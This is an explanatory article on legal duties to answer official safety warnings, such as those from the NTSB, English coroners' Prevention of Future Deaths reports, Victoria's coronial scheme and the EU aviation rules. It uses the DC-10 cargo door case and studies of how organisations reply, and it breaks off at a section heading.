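# Duties to Respond to Official Safety Warnings and Recommendations

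## What a duty to respond is and how it is meant to work

A duty to respond is a legal obligation on the recipient of an official safety warning or recommendation (the addressee) to reply in writing to the body that made it (the issuer). The reply is usually due by a deadline and often public, but the addressee may refuse to take the recommended action. Legislatures have attached such duties mainly to the work of accident investigators and coroners, who establish why people died but cannot order anyone to make changes. In the United States, the Secretary of Transportation has 90 days to answer a recommendation from the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. In England and Wales, a coroner who sees a risk of further deaths must send a Prevention of Future Deaths (PFD) report to someone able to reduce it, and the addressee has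 56 days to reply, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Reports to Prevent Future Deaths*.

### The DC-10 cargo door

On 12 June 1972, the rear cargo door of an American Airlines DC-10 came open at about 12,000 feet, shortly after the plane left Detroit. The hold lost pressure, and the cabin floor above partly collapsed into it. This broke or damaged the control cables that ran through the floor beams to the tail and the engines, but nobody died.

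The Board sent its letter to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the regulator of US civil aviation, on 6 July. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations A-72-97 & 98* (1972) reported that the door's latches had not closed fully and that the features meant to expose this had failed. A small vent door should have stayed open and kept the aircraft from pressurising. Tests at the manufacturer had shown that about 120 pounds of force on the handle would shut the vent door even with the locking pins out of place, and the cockpit light had probably indicated that the door was safe. The Board recommended that the FAA require a lock whose handle and vent door physically could not close unless the pins had engaged. It also recommended requiring vents between the cabin and hold, so that a sudden loss of pressure below would not collapse the floor.

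According to Design News' *Designed for Disaster* (2009), the FAA's Western Region had already started work on an airworthiness directive, a binding order that makes airlines modify aircraft. The FAA's administrator then spoke to the president of the manufacturer's Douglas division, and they agreed on voluntary action instead. Time's *Debacle of the DC-10* calls this "a gentleman's agreement" that let the manufacturer make its own repair on its own schedule, and adds that FAA inspectors had known since 1970 that a cargo hatch had blown off during certification tests. On 3 March 1974 a Turkish Airlines DC-10 took off from Orly for London with 346 people aboard, a date and number that The MacNeil/Lehrer Report's *Air Safety* confirms. The rear cargo door failed again, and everyone aboard died.

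Three days after the crash, the FAA took its first mandatory action on the door, ordering airlines to carry out three of the manufacturer's service bulletins. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations A-74-27 thru A-74-29* (1974) notes that all three predated the Board's 1972 letter. One, dated 30 May 1972, also predated the Detroit flight. The Board judged that the order would substantially reduce the risk but fell short of what it had asked for twenty months earlier. A bulletin from October 1973 described an adequate lock, and the Board asked the FAA to make it mandatory.

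The NTSB's full accident report, *American Airlines, Inc. McDonnell Douglas DC-10-10, N103AA, Near Windsor, Ontario, Canada* (1973), includes the FAA's response to the two recommendations in an appendix. The Board had also written back in February 1973 to argue that partial venting of the floor would help if complete venting proved impossible. No statute required the FAA to respond at the time, and the exchange did not lead to a mandatory repair.

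Congress gave the Board its reply rule in the Transportation Safety Act of 1974, within a year of the Paris crash, but the dates count against a simple account in which the crash led to the rule. The Senate Committee on Commerce's *Independent safety board act of 1974* (1975) records a first hearing in September 1973, six months before the crash, and further hearings on 9 and 10 April 1974. By April, legislators were certainly thinking about the DC-10. The House Committee on Interstate and Foreign Commerce's *Review of procedures and policies of the FAA and NTSB* (1974) records hearings on its cargo doors on 27 March and 9 April.

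But the Senate Committee on Commerce's *Transportation Safety Act of 1974* (1974) bases its case for reform on political interference with the Board, which was then part of the Department of Transportation. The senators said that White House staff had pressed to have the Board's executive director removed, and that the FAA's two most senior officials had asked in 1970 for the chance to rewrite accident reports before publication. They did not include the cargo door among their reasons. They came closest when they complained that the FAA had failed to act on many of the Board's recommendations. The crash may well have helped the bill pass, but nothing in this record shows that it led to the reply rule.

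The committee's account of that rule clearly explains how a duty to respond should work. The Board could not force the Secretary to act, but he would have to answer in writing, within 60 days in the Senate's version. He could accept the recommendation and give a timetable for action, or reject all or part of it and give detailed reasons. The aim was to make him give the recommendation "serious consideration". The Act, which President Ford signed on 3 January 1975, set the deadline at 90 days.

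A bare obligation to reply would have added nothing in 1972, because the FAA replied without one. A rule that made the agency publish either a timetable for a binding order or a reasoned refusal might have made a difference. The FAA's informal understanding with the manufacturer was neither, and the administrator would have had some trouble presenting it as one or the other.

### Findings, recommendations, orders and duties

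People use several terms loosely in this field. A finding is a statement that a risk exists, with the evidence for it. In the DC-10 case, for example, the finding was that the vent door would close under 120 pounds of force while the pins were out. A recommendation joins a finding to a proposed action, such as a new lock. An order binds the person who receives it, as an airworthiness directive binds an airline. A duty to act obliges someone to remove a danger whether or not anyone has warned them of it, as an employer must keep a workplace reasonably safe. A duty to respond obliges the addressee only to answer.

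In England and Wales, a coroner's Prevention of Future Deaths (PFD) report raises a concern, and the addressee chooses the remedy. This fits the argument of Kirton-Darling (2023), in *Death, social reform and the scrutiny of social welfare provision*, that an inquest should uncover the need for reform and leave the proposals to others. Responses to PFD reports are harder to check than responses to a specific recommendation, such as fitting a particular lock to an aircraft, because somebody must first decide whether the chosen remedy is good enough.

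The results of a duty to respond need to be measured in two ways. The response rate is the share of warnings that receive an answer, whatever the answer contains. Follow-through means that the addressee has carried out the recommended action or an adequate substitute. Closure is the issuer's decision to stop pursuing a recommendation, and it comes with a verdict on what the addressee did. InvestigateTV's *Up in the Air* counted nearly a quarter of the NTSB's recommendations to the FAA over 25 years as closed with unacceptable action or replaced after a later crash.

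A recommendation is supplanted when the addressee takes the recommended action for other reasons. The FAA's order of March 1974 shows how easily a supplanted recommendation can be mistaken for a successful one. The agency issued the order three days after a crash, having declined to act for twenty months after receiving the recommendation letter. If the issuer counted every door modified after that date as a success for its letter, it would be taking credit for the effect of the crash.

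Comply-or-explain rules are related to the duty to respond but stricter. They make compliance the default and require an addressee who does not comply to explain why publicly.

### How coroners came to receive answers

The duty to respond to coroners is newer than the American one and developed in stages. Inquest juries in England and Wales could once add a rider to their verdict, recommending how to prevent similar deaths. The government abolished riders in 1980. Coroners could still write to a person or authority able to act, a power that became Rule 43 of the Coroners Rules 1984, but the recipient did not have to reply.

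From 17 July 2008, an amended Rule 43 obliged every recipient of a coroner's report to reply within 56 days, according to the Ministry of Justice's *Summary of Reports and Responses under Rule 43 of the Coroners Rules* (2012). The reply had to give details of action taken or planned, or explain why no action was necessary. The new rule also let coroners write about risks unlike the one that had caused the death they were investigating, and let the Lord Chancellor, the minister responsible for the courts, publish reports and responses.

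For five years, then, recipients had to respond to coroners' reports, though coroners did not have to write them. In the six months from April 2011 coroners issued 210 reports, from only 61 of the 114 coroner districts. The ministry attributed the variation to differences in the kinds of death coroners investigated and to inquests where the coroner was satisfied that someone had already fixed the problem. That is plausible, but some coroners may also have been less inclined to write reports. Since 2013 the Coroners and Justice Act 2009 has required coroners to report whenever they find a risk of future deaths and believe the recipient may be able to act on it.

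Australia adopted similar duties after a national inquiry. The Royal Commission into Aboriginal Deaths in Custody, which sat from 1987 to 1991, found that coroners had provided little critical analysis of why prisoners died and that the authorities often never heard about the issues the better coroners raised. Civil Liberties Australia's *Coronial inquests should be saving lives* reviews a national study by Ray Watterson, Penny Brown and John McKenzie of what had changed by 2006. Only the Northern Territory, South Australia and the Australian Capital Territory had any law requiring a response. Only the Northern Territory required government agencies to answer every recommendation and presented the answers to its parliament. Elsewhere, agencies had weak systems or none for following up recommendations, and some had lost the recommendations. In September 2006 a committee of the Victorian parliament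 proposed compulsory public replies, and Victoria's scheme came into force in November 2009.

### Why an answer might change conduct

Apart from the senators' remark about serious consideration, the drafters of these laws left little theory of how a duty to respond is meant to work. Most of what follows comes from the study of organisations.

The simplest way a duty to respond works is by drawing attention to a problem. *A Behavioral Theory of the Firm* (1963), by Richard Cyert and James March, described organisations that deal with problems one at a time, as each becomes pressing, and look for solutions only when forced to. A letter with a statutory deadline creates that pressure. Someone has to open it, find out who is responsible for the ward or junction in question, and put a draft before a person senior enough to sign for the organisation. That person can no longer say that the matter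 never reached them. A duty to respond can therefore ensure that a senior person decides, but not that the decision is right. In the DC-10 case, the FAA's administrator already knew about the door, and according to Design News, his personal involvement stopped the directive that his regional staff were preparing.

Having to give reasons may also improve the decision. Jennifer Lerner and Philip Tetlock concluded in a 1999 review of psychological experiments on accountability that people think more self-critically when they learn, before forming a view, that they must justify themselves to a well-informed audience whose opinion they do not know. If people have already committed themselves, the same demand tends to make them defend what they have done. The experiments mostly involved individuals in laboratories, so it is uncertain how well the findings apply to hospitals and ministries. If they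 do apply, they suggest that a warning works best before its recipient has committed to a position. Many PFD reports arrive close to the worst time, after an inquest at which the addressee's lawyers have spent days defending its conduct.

Publication lets people other than the issuer, such as bereaved families, journalists and rival experts, compare a response with what later happens. Watterson and his colleagues found that media attention and public advocacy made action on coroners' recommendations more likely. Organisations can also be publicly named for failing to respond. The Ministry of Justice listed in an annex those that had missed the deadline without an extension or an interim reply, and the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary now keeps a public page of non-responders, removing each name when a response arrives. Because only a failure to reply leads to being named, an addressee who replies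 on time with an empty letter does not appear on the page.

A written warning also establishes the date from which the addressee knew of a danger, which can matter a good deal if someone is later hurt in the same way and sues. How much pressure this puts on the addressee depends on what evidence the courts may consider. Congress deliberately weakened that pressure in 1974 by barring the use of the Board's accident reports as evidence in damages suits. The Senate Committee on Commerce explained that it wanted to keep the Board free of such litigation. Fear of a lawsuit gives an addressee a reason to repair the hazard, but also a reason to let lawyers write the reply.

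The last way a duty to respond can work is through the legislature. The Senate's bill, in the copy held by the Gerald R. Ford Presidential Library, required the Board to report to Congress every year on its recommendations and the "observed response" to each. Officials had already shown that they took such reports seriously. In March 1973 an assistant secretary of transportation had the Board's chairman warn its Republican members that they could face discipline over the contents of the next annual report. The senators believed that the administration objected to the Board's plan to describe how the FAA had treated its recommendations. The chairman maintained that the dispute was only about the Board's place within the department, and that he was told in a later call to ignore the threat.

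The Board still asks Congress to turn its recommendations into law, though legislators change them in the process. Aero Corner's *NTSB Presses Congress to Enact All 50 DCA Collision Safety Fixes* describes the Board's public campaign after the collision near Washington's Reagan National Airport. The Senate passed one bill in December 2025, and the House passed a different one in April 2026 by 396 votes to 10. The Board's chair considered the House bill weaker than what the Board had recommended.

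### Why it might not

The first danger is symbolic compliance, where the addressee responds formally but does not change its practice. John Meyer and Brian Rowan argued in 1977 that organisations often adopt formal procedures because the outside world expects them, then keep those procedures only loosely connected to daily work. Lauren Edelman found in 1992 that American employers subject to civil rights law similarly created offices and rules that showed attention to the law, whether or not these changed who got hired. She thought this was most likely where a law is ambiguous, emphasises procedure and is weakly enforced. A duty to respond is designed to emphasise procedure and to have weak enforcement.

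It is also hard to detect from the letters. The Ministry of Justice wrote in 2012 that "most responses suggest that lessons have already been learned", and took this as a sign that addressees treated the concerns seriously. But the ministry was summarising the addressees' own accounts.

Vague promises are a milder form of the same problem. Eric Eisenberg argued in 1984 that organisations often use ambiguity strategically, because people with different aims can agree on the same loose words and the author can later deny any particular reading. Replies in the ministry's bulletin vary in how specific they are. After a two-day-old baby died in his mother's bed at the Royal London Hospital, the coroner asked for the bed-sharing leaflet to be available in other languages and given out earlier in the mother's stay. The hospital trust replied that it now gave out a Bengali translation on admission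 to the ward and that midwives made rounds every two hours, both of which a visitor could check in an afternoon.

In the other case, a man with convictions for harassing women had murdered his former girlfriend, and the coroner raised eight points with the Home Secretary. Some received firm answers, including a one-year pilot of a scheme for telling people about a partner's violent past. The coroner also asked for a maximum time limit on police bail. The reply was that bail should be time-limited, with specific reasons for anything beyond three weeks, and that a continuing review would consider the legislation further, but it gave no date by which this would happen.

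A recipient can legitimately respond to a recommendation by refusing it. When a coroner wrote about errors with large initial doses of medicine at Sunderland Royal Hospital, the Department of Health replied that national guidance already existed and that it planned no more. Readers can disagree with that position, but a promise to keep matters under review gives them nothing specific to disagree with.

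The most serious failure is that organisations answer instead of acting. Robert Merton described in 1940 how officials come to treat a rule as an end in itself. A duty that measures punctuality encourages this, because a compliance team can reach a perfect response rate without making anything safer. Nils Brunsson argued in *The Organization of Hypocrisy* (1989) that organisations facing conflicting demands satisfy some people with talk and others with action, so a statement in favour of a change can make the change less urgent by calming those who wanted it. If he is right, a well-written reply may sometimes do harm. The exchange of letters over the DC-10 is at least consistent with his account. By early 1973 there had been a response and a rejoinder, but the fleet was still flying without a compulsory modification to the door.

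The main regimes differ most in whom they bind and in what becomes of the answers.

| Regime | Issuer | Addressee | Deadline | Are answers published? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| United States, Act of 1974 | NTSB | Secretary of Transportation | 90 days | Yes, the Board makes copies available |
| England and Wales, amended Rule 43, 2008 to 2013 | Coroner | Any recipient of a report | 56 days | At the Lord Chancellor's discretion, in full or in summary |
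| Victoria, from November 2009 | Coroner | Public bodies | Three months | Yes, online |
| England and Wales, PFD reports, from 2013 | Coroner | Any person or organisation that may be able to act | 56 days | In most cases, by the Chief Coroner |

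## Setting the terms: who must answer, by when and with what

The laws that create a duty to respond are short. The American one, section 1135 of Title 49 (Transportation) of the US Code, fills about a page. The English one is a paragraph in a 2009 Act, with two regulations that supply the detail. A few words can therefore decide which bodies may ignore a warning and whether outsiders can judge if a reply was useful.

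### Who must answer

Section 1135 requires only the Secretary of Transportation to respond. The NTSB also writes to airlines, manufacturers and other bodies, but the section does not require them to reply. In *Responding to our Safety Recommendations*, the Board asks recipients to explain within 90 days what they have done or will do, with a timeline.

The duty binds one person, the Secretary, but it covers much of the federal rule-making that the Board wants to influence because the Secretary's department includes the FAA and other transport regulators. Congress still made special provision for pipelines in a 2002 law, which directs the Secretary and the heads of the pipeline safety offices to "fully comply" with section 1135 when the Board writes about pipelines. Elsewhere in the department, an internal instruction, the US Department of Transportation's *DOT Order 2000.2* (2026), requires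 whoever receives the letter, whether the Secretary or the head of an agency, to make sure an initial reply goes back.

Under section 72 of Victoria's Coroners Act 2008, a coroner may make recommendations to any minister, public statutory authority or entity. The authorities and entities must reply, according to the Coroners Court of Victoria's *Recommendations Report* (2026). *Coronial jurisdiction in focus*, a guide by the law firm Lander & Rogers, explains that ministers often reply but don't have to. A public hospital must therefore answer a coroner, but the health minister who funds it need not. This matters most when the remedy is money or new legislation, which a hospital cannot supply.

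The word "entity" is also ambiguous. The wording alone doesn't make clear whether "public" describes the entity as well as the authority, and so whether the duty covers private bodies such as nursing homes or toy manufacturers. Lander & Rogers describe it as a duty on public authorities. Any law based on the Victorian model should state whether it covers private companies.

A coroner in England and Wales can require almost anyone to respond, because the report goes to any person or organisation that the coroner believes may have power to act. Under the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's 2026 bench book for coroners, coroners should find someone senior enough to hold that power, and they may not send reports to judges about their decisions. A report of 24 July 2025 on the death of James Scott, which the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Prevention of Future Death Reports* lists among road deaths,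 went to Hampshire County Council and to National Highways, the company that runs England's main roads. Both had to answer. The English rule lets a coroner write without knowing for certain who can fix a problem, but nobody coordinates the answers, so each recipient can explain, perhaps truthfully, that another recipient is responsible.

When the issuer can choose the addressee, there is a case for writing to the regulator. A working paper for ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation, argued that naming regulators as formal addressees strengthens follow-up even when somebody else must do the work. For example, coroners' reports on the rules for flying displays followed the 2015 Shoreham Airshow crash, in which a Hawker Hunter jet came down on a main road and killed eleven people. According to Wilson (2026), in *Prevention of Future Deaths Reports*, these reports contributed to significant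 revisions of the Civil Aviation Authority's guidance. The Air Accidents Investigation Branch was investigating the crash separately, so it is hard to say how much of the change was due to the coroners' reports.

### What sets off the duty

In the United States, the Secretary's duty to respond begins when the Board submits a recommendation about transportation safety, and the Board decides when to submit one.

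In England and Wales, the law also binds the issuer. A coroner must report if something in the investigation raises a concern that a danger to other people's lives persists or will arise, and if, in the coroner's opinion, someone should act to remove or reduce the risk. The first condition is a fairly low threshold.

The second condition leaves a lot to the individual coroner's judgment. In *Dillon* (2022), the High Court held that a coroner must reach the opinion rationally, but that two coroners could reasonably reach opposite opinions on the same facts. The coroner may also consider whether there is any realistic prospect that the recipient will act, taking cost into account. This sensibly avoids pointless correspondence, but it also means that a body with no money may never have to explain itself in public, even though the public might most want an explanation in such cases.

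A coroner can report a risk that did not cause the death. Older guidance from the Chief Coroner, the judge who oversees the coroner system, gives the example of a man who hanged himself in a house where the police had allowed him to have firearms despite a history of violence. The guns had nothing to do with his death, but the coroner could still report on the police checks. The coroner's report after the Grenfell Tower fire included concerns about survivors' mental health. But the guidance discourages reports on anything the investigation did not properly explore, such as a witness's passing remark about another kind of operation.

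If the matter carries no risk of death, the coroner can only write an ordinary letter, which nobody has to answer. After Ian Tomlinson died during the G20 protests in London in 2009, the coroner was worried by evidence about police vetting that had no bearing on Tomlinson's death or on future deaths. The coroner wrote to the Home Secretary, who later changed the vetting arrangements. This is only one case, but it suggests that addressees can act even when they have no duty to respond.

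A hospital or company can also avoid a report by fixing the problem by the end of the inquest. The coroner can then hardly hold the opinion that it should act, so the conditions for a report are not met. Drafters should probably welcome this, because it gives an organisation that expects criticism a reason to make repairs before the coroner decides. European air accident investigators work in a similar way. According to aviationreporting.eu's *Safety Recommendations*, they raise safety issues early with those involved and prefer them to act at once so that no recommendation is necessary. However, the system becomes harder to evaluate, because these repairs leave no report, reply or entry in the statistics, even when the threat of a report produced them.

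### Raising a concern or prescribing an action

English coroners may not tell the recipients of their reports what action to take. The Chief Coroner's current form, *Report to Prevent Future Deaths*, allows 250 words for a statement of the matters of concern, which "must not propose what action should be taken". In a standard sentence earlier in the form, the coroner states that there is a significant risk of future deaths unless the recipients act, and that they have the power to do so.

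The rule comes from the courts. In *Re Clegg*, a 1996 case about a hospital death, Lord Justice Phillips held that a coroner could make only general recommendations, and that the National Health Service had to work out in detail how to implement them. The usual wording comes from Lady Justice Hallett, who ruled in 2011, as coroner for the 52 people killed in the London bombings of 7 July 2005, that a coroner's function is "to identify points of concern, not to prescribe solutions". She then made nine recommendations. According to the Chief Coroner's guidance, these were consistent with her ruling because they only proposed reviews. For instance, she recommended that the London Resilience Team review the joint training of frontline staff for major incidents, but did not suggest what the review should conclude.

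Under the older guidance, a coroner could ask an organisation to consider reviewing how its staff use ladders safely, but could not ask for new ladders. The 2026 bench book still permits coroners to propose reviews, but the 2026 form bars them from proposing any action. A review is arguably an action, so a cautious coroner will not propose one.

The best argument for restraint is that a coroner has heard evidence on one death, often from witnesses who were there to explain it rather than to compare the costs of different remedies, whereas the people who run the service know what else would have to change. A wrong prescription could do harm, or could let the recipient easily refuse it on technical grounds without discussing the underlying danger.

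The argument against stating a concern without recommending a remedy is that the recipient can easily satisfy it on paper. If a coroner writes that staff did not know how to use a piece of equipment, the recipient can respond with an email to all staff, a half-day course or a new machine. The report does not rank these responses, so the recipient chooses the remedy and, in practice, the standard for judging it.

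Air accident investigators do propose remedies. The European regulation defines a safety recommendation as a proposal by the investigating authority, and the NTSB described the lock it wanted in its letter about the DC-10. These bodies can take the risk because they employ engineers and pilots and can test an idea before recommending it. According to aviationreporting.eu, a committee considers whether the evidence supports each recommendation and whether the addressee is the right one, and the addressee then sees a draft. English law does not require a coroner to consult the recipient, although the bench book says it may be worth asking what has changed since the death.

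A prescribed action is not necessarily useful. The ICAO paper called a recommendation to follow existing procedures useless because it states the obvious. It also observed that an addressee may hesitate to make an expensive correction for fear of finding, years later, that it made little difference. Both are reasons to do the analysis before sending the letter.

A body with technical staff and time to consult should propose a specific action and accept an equally good substitute. A body without them does better to raise a concern, but it can still describe the danger precisely enough for an outsider to check whether it has been removed, for example by stating that "the door can close while the locking pins are out".

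### The deadline

The main regimes allow eight weeks to three months to respond, which is enough time to decide whether to make repairs but not to complete most of them. Disputes are more likely to be about when that period starts.

Regulation 29 of the Coroners (Investigations) Regulations 2013 counts the 56 days from the date the coroner sends the report. The official form counts them from the date of the report, and the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's 2026 *FAQs* count them from receipt. The regulation is the law, and the three dates will usually fall close together. But delays in sending and delivering a report could produce three different deadlines, and recipients who miss theirs may be named on a public list. The form solves most of the problem by making the coroner write in the actual deadline. If the coroner in the James Scott case sent the report on the day it was dated, the two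 road authorities had until 18 September 2025.

Coroners may extend the period for responding, even if the recipient asks after it has expired. The regulation does not limit the length of an extension or list grounds for one. Since 2026, coroners have had to tell the Chief Coroner's office about each extension, so that the office does not list recipients with extensions as having failed to respond. A drafter who allows extensions might also require the issuer to publish the new deadline, because outsiders otherwise cannot tell whether a response is overdue or its deadline has been extended.

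Section 1135 gives the Secretary 90 days from receipt to respond, with no procedure for extensions and no shorter period for emergencies. The Board wanted a shorter period for these, and its own order asks for replies to urgent recommendations within 30 days. An earlier FAA order stated that neither the FAA's nor the department's instructions included this limit, and committed the agency only to dealing with urgent recommendations as quickly as possible. The department's 2026 order adopts the 30-day limit. A determined issuer can therefore get a shorter deadline without a new statute, although a later Secretary could remove it as easily.

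Article 18 of the European Union's *Regulation (EU) No 996/2010* (2010) requires the addressee to acknowledge the letter and then to answer within 90 days of receiving it. The acknowledgement is useful because it removes the excuse that the letter got lost, which otherwise tends to come up only after the deadline has passed.

All these deadlines apply only to the written reply. Wilson describes a fatal hot air balloon accident in June 2023. Air accident investigators reported in May 2024, and a coroner's PFD report on the regulation of competitive ballooning followed in August. The PFD report contributed to new Civil Aviation Authority safety guidance for balloon events, published in April 2026. Fourteen months passed between the death and the coroner's report, and another twenty before the guidance. Halving the 56-day deadline would have saved four weeks out of nearly three years.

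The bench book recommends that coroners send reports within ten working days of the end of the inquest. It also lets them report before the inquest if the matter is urgent, they have considered all the relevant evidence available, and they expect little more. Sending reports sooner is likely to do more for safety than setting a stricter deadline for replies.

### What the answer must contain

Congress requires the Secretary to state in his response whether he intends to carry out procedures to adopt all of the recommendation, to adopt part of it, or to refuse it. He must enclose a proposed timetable if he adopts any of it and give detailed reasons for any part he refuses. Partial adoption is the most important category, because without it an addressee could accept the easy part of a recommendation and ignore the rest without explanation.

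A recipient can only adopt or refuse a specific proposal. Regulation 29 deals with concerns, so it requires the answer to contain either details of action taken or proposed, with a timetable, or an explanation of why the recipient proposes none. It has no category for partial action. A recipient that reports action on only one of eight concerns has given details of action, and it is open to interpretation whether it must also explain why it proposes nothing on the other seven. A drafter could avoid the question by requiring a separate answer to each concern.

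Regulation 29 also accepts action by the recipient "or any other person whether in response to the report or otherwise". This makes sense for safety, since a repaired ward is safe whoever repaired it and for whatever reason, but it makes the effect of the duty harder to measure. A hospital can list improvements it had planned years earlier, and it need not separate them from changes it made because the coroner wrote. Recommendations supplanted by earlier plans will therefore look like successes. Adding a line to the form to ask when the recipient decided on each action would take almost no effort.

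Victoria requires less. Its public bodies must state what action, if any, they have taken or will take. As the Court describes the duty, they need not explain why they are taking no action or say when they will complete any action they plan.

| Regime | The answer must state | Reasons for inaction | Timetable |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, section 1135 | Whether the Secretary will adopt all, part or none of the recommendation | Required, in detail | Required for whatever he adopts |
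| England and Wales, Regulation 29 | Action taken or proposed, by anyone | Required if the recipient proposes none | Required |
| Victoria, section 72, as the Coroners Court of Victoria describes it | What action, if any, the body has taken or will take | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| European Union, Article 18 | Actions taken or under consideration | Required | Where appropriate |

Sutherland, Kemp and colleagues, who studied how organisations responded to the Victorian law, trace the law to concerns that organisations often ignored recommendations. The state legislator who moved the amendment later wrote, in the Australian Greens' *Coronial recommendations*, that replies varied greatly. When the legislator asked ministers whether agencies had carried out particular recommendations, some pointed to the department's reply on the court's website. The legislator already had that reply,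 which recorded only what the agency had promised to do.

Congress has partly addressed this by requiring the Secretary, since 2010, to report every year on the Board's recommendations about airline operations. The report must list those he has accepted but not completed and those he has refused in the past year, and explain why he missed any deadline in his own timetable. The department's 2026 order also requires its agencies to report internally by 1 December each year, giving a written status and their next steps for every open NTSB recommendation. Such requirements do not always last, however. In 2024 Congress repealed a separate duty in section 1135 to send it annual reports on regulatory status.

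The European rule demands the most of the issuer in judging whether a reply is good enough. The investigating authority has 60 days from receiving a reply to assess it. It can classify the reply as adequate, partially adequate or not adequate, and may write back with its reasons and ask the addressee to reconsider. According to aviationreporting.eu, rating a reply "adequate" does not mean the addressee has finished the work. The NTSB also grades replies, and a refusal can lead to a second round of letters. In England, the coroner's role ends with the report. Coroners do not assess replies and cannot penalise a poor one, so families, journalists and other readers have to judge the replies themselves.

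### Publication and redaction

English law gives nobody the job of judging replies, so accountability depends largely on publication. Regulation 29 allows, but does not require, the Chief Coroner to publish a response, in full or in summary. The Chief Coroner's *Prevention of Future Deaths Reports Publication Policy* (2026) creates a presumption in favour of publishing. This presumption is based on open justice and the need for scrutiny, so that people can recognise common themes and hold organisations to their promises.

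The Chief Coroner usually removes personal details, including every individual's name except that of the person who died, but leaves in the names of organisations. The other main category of removed material is little-known information that could help someone cause a death, such as the name of a novel poison and how to obtain it, the quantity used, the websites a person consulted or the location of a suicide spot. But if a coroner is concerned that an unregulated chemical is on open sale, its name is what a shopkeeper or parent most needs to know. The policy allows the Chief Coroner to keep a detail if removing it would significantly inhibit public understanding of the lesson.

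Where redaction would make a document incomprehensible, or could not reduce the risk enough, the Chief Coroner may withhold it. A short notice then appears in its place. Coroners must not redact documents before sending them to the Chief Coroner, according to the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's summary of the changes, so one office applies the same standard to all of them. Anyone may ask the local coroner for a copy, and the coroner decides separately whether to release the original. This keeps dangerous details off a searchable website while still letting the coroner release them to a researcher with a good reason.

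The 2026 policy also requires coroners to wait until the 56 days and any extension are over, then send the report, the replies and any objections to publication together. Under the earlier practice, the James Scott report went online four days after its date, long before either road authority had to reply. Readers now see the warning and any reply together, which is fairer to the recipient and makes a missing reply obvious. But the public learns of a continuing danger at least two months later. The bench book advises coroners that future publication is unlikely to be a good reason to refuse a journalist who asks for the report now. This helps only people who already know the report exists. For hazards that people could avoid themselves, it seems better to publish the warning at once and add the reply later.

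The policy is most awkward when the coroner has made a mistake. A coroner cannot withdraw a report after issuing it, even on realising that it rests on a misunderstanding. Under the bench book, the recipient's remedy is to reply that it will take no action and explain why. But the Chief Coroner will not let recipients use publication to challenge a coroner's decision to issue a report, and may leave such a reply off the website. A hospital that writes "we propose no action because the ward already has the alarm" is probably safe. If it adds "and the coroner should have known this", the mistaken report may appear online with a notice in place of the hospital's reply. The hospital can go to court or ask the Chief Coroner to reconsider publication, but she will not consider whether the coroner ought to have issued the report. A drafter could avoid this problem by letting the issuer attach a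 correction.

Other regimes have moved towards openness. The NTSB must publish every recommendation and response in a free online database. Before Congress tightened the requirement in 2024, it only had to make copies available at reasonable cost. The Coroners Court of Victoria publishes all the responses it receives. The European Union's 2012 rules, under the heading *Status of responses to safety recommendations*, limited access to replies to the addressees of recommendations and some foreign investigators, who had to apply to the European Commission. A 2019 decision opened the replies to the public, but only those recorded after it. Addressees may also publish their own replies. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency, which receives many of these recommendations, does so in annual reviews such as its *2024 Annual Safety Recommendations Review* (2024).

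### One report and its reply

The case of the baby who died at the Royal London Hospital is a good test of these rules because the coroner asked only for a bed-sharing leaflet to be offered in more languages and handed out earlier. The hospital trust responded by providing a Bengali translation on admission and having midwives make rounds every two hours.

The coroner wrote to the trust, which ran the ward and could change the leaflet. An American-style rule, binding only a minister, would have put the duty to respond on the Department of Health, which would have had to pass the letter down to the trust. Section 72 would probably have covered the trust as a public authority.

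A coroner using the 2026 form could not ask for translations today, and would have to write that mothers who read other languages had no version of the leaflet and that it came too late in their stay. Little would be lost, since the remedy is obvious from the concern. But several repairs could have answered a concern about the DC-10's cargo door that specified no remedy, including the service bulletins that the Board later found insufficient.

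The trust's reply satisfies Regulation 29. It gives details of action already taken, so there is nothing to put in a timetable. The midwives' rounds also count, whether or not the trust introduced them because of this death, and the trust did not have to explain whether it had.

Under section 1135 the same reply would have been incomplete. The coroner asked for other languages and the trust reported only one, so this would have counted as partial adoption and the trust would have had to give reasons for not doing the rest. It may have had a good reason, for example that nearly all the mothers who needed a translation read Bengali. Under Article 18, an investigator would have had 60 days to classify the reply and might have called it partially adequate because it covered only one language, whereas no English official had to ask about the others.

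If the trust sent its answer now, the Chief Coroner would normally publish it with the report after the 56 days, without staff names. Nothing in it would fall under the rule on dangerous information. A midwife at another hospital could read both, notice that they mention only one translation, and ask the trust about the rest.

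## Judging an answer and following it to completion

A reader comparing a warning with its reply has to decide whether the reply commits anyone to do anything. A reply can arrive on time, signed by a chief executive, and still leave this unclear.

*Mandatory responses to public health and safety recommendations issued by coroners* (Sutherland, Kemp and Studdert, 2016) analysed 282 pairs of recommendations and replies from the first three years of Victoria's duty to respond. Most replies reached the court within the three months allowed and were signed by senior or executive management. But the organisation stated explicitly whether it had acted or would act in only 44% of the pairs.

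Victoria's law asks for exactly that statement, so on a strict reading more than half of these replies fell short of the duty itself.

The researchers also found that ambiguity in a reply was strongly associated with lack of implementation. Vague writing may not be the cause, because an organisation that has decided against a recommendation may prefer not to admit it, and one that hasn't decided has nothing definite to report. Requiring clearer replies might produce honest refusals without improving safety. The association is still useful to issuers, who can use vague replies to identify, within three months, which recommendations probably need chasing.

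The Coroners Court of Victoria now sorts replies by whether the addressee accepted the recommendation. For the year to March 2021, the Coroners Court of Victoria (2021) reported 183 recommendations and 128 responses accepting them in full, with 18 more accepting in part or proposing an alternative. For the sixteen months to December 2022, the Coroners Court of Victoria (2023) reported 292 recommendations and 170 full acceptances. Dividing acceptances by recommendations doesn't give an exact acceptance rate, because a coroner can send one recommendation to several bodies and get several responses. The acceptances are also undertakings that may not have been carried out.

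The legislator who had pressed ministers about implementation also asked Victoria's Attorney-General to consider setting up a body to monitor it. The reply of 23 March 2016, which the Australian Greens published, called the Act effective and cited the deadline for responses and their online publication, neither of which shows whether recommendations are carried out.

### Reading a reply

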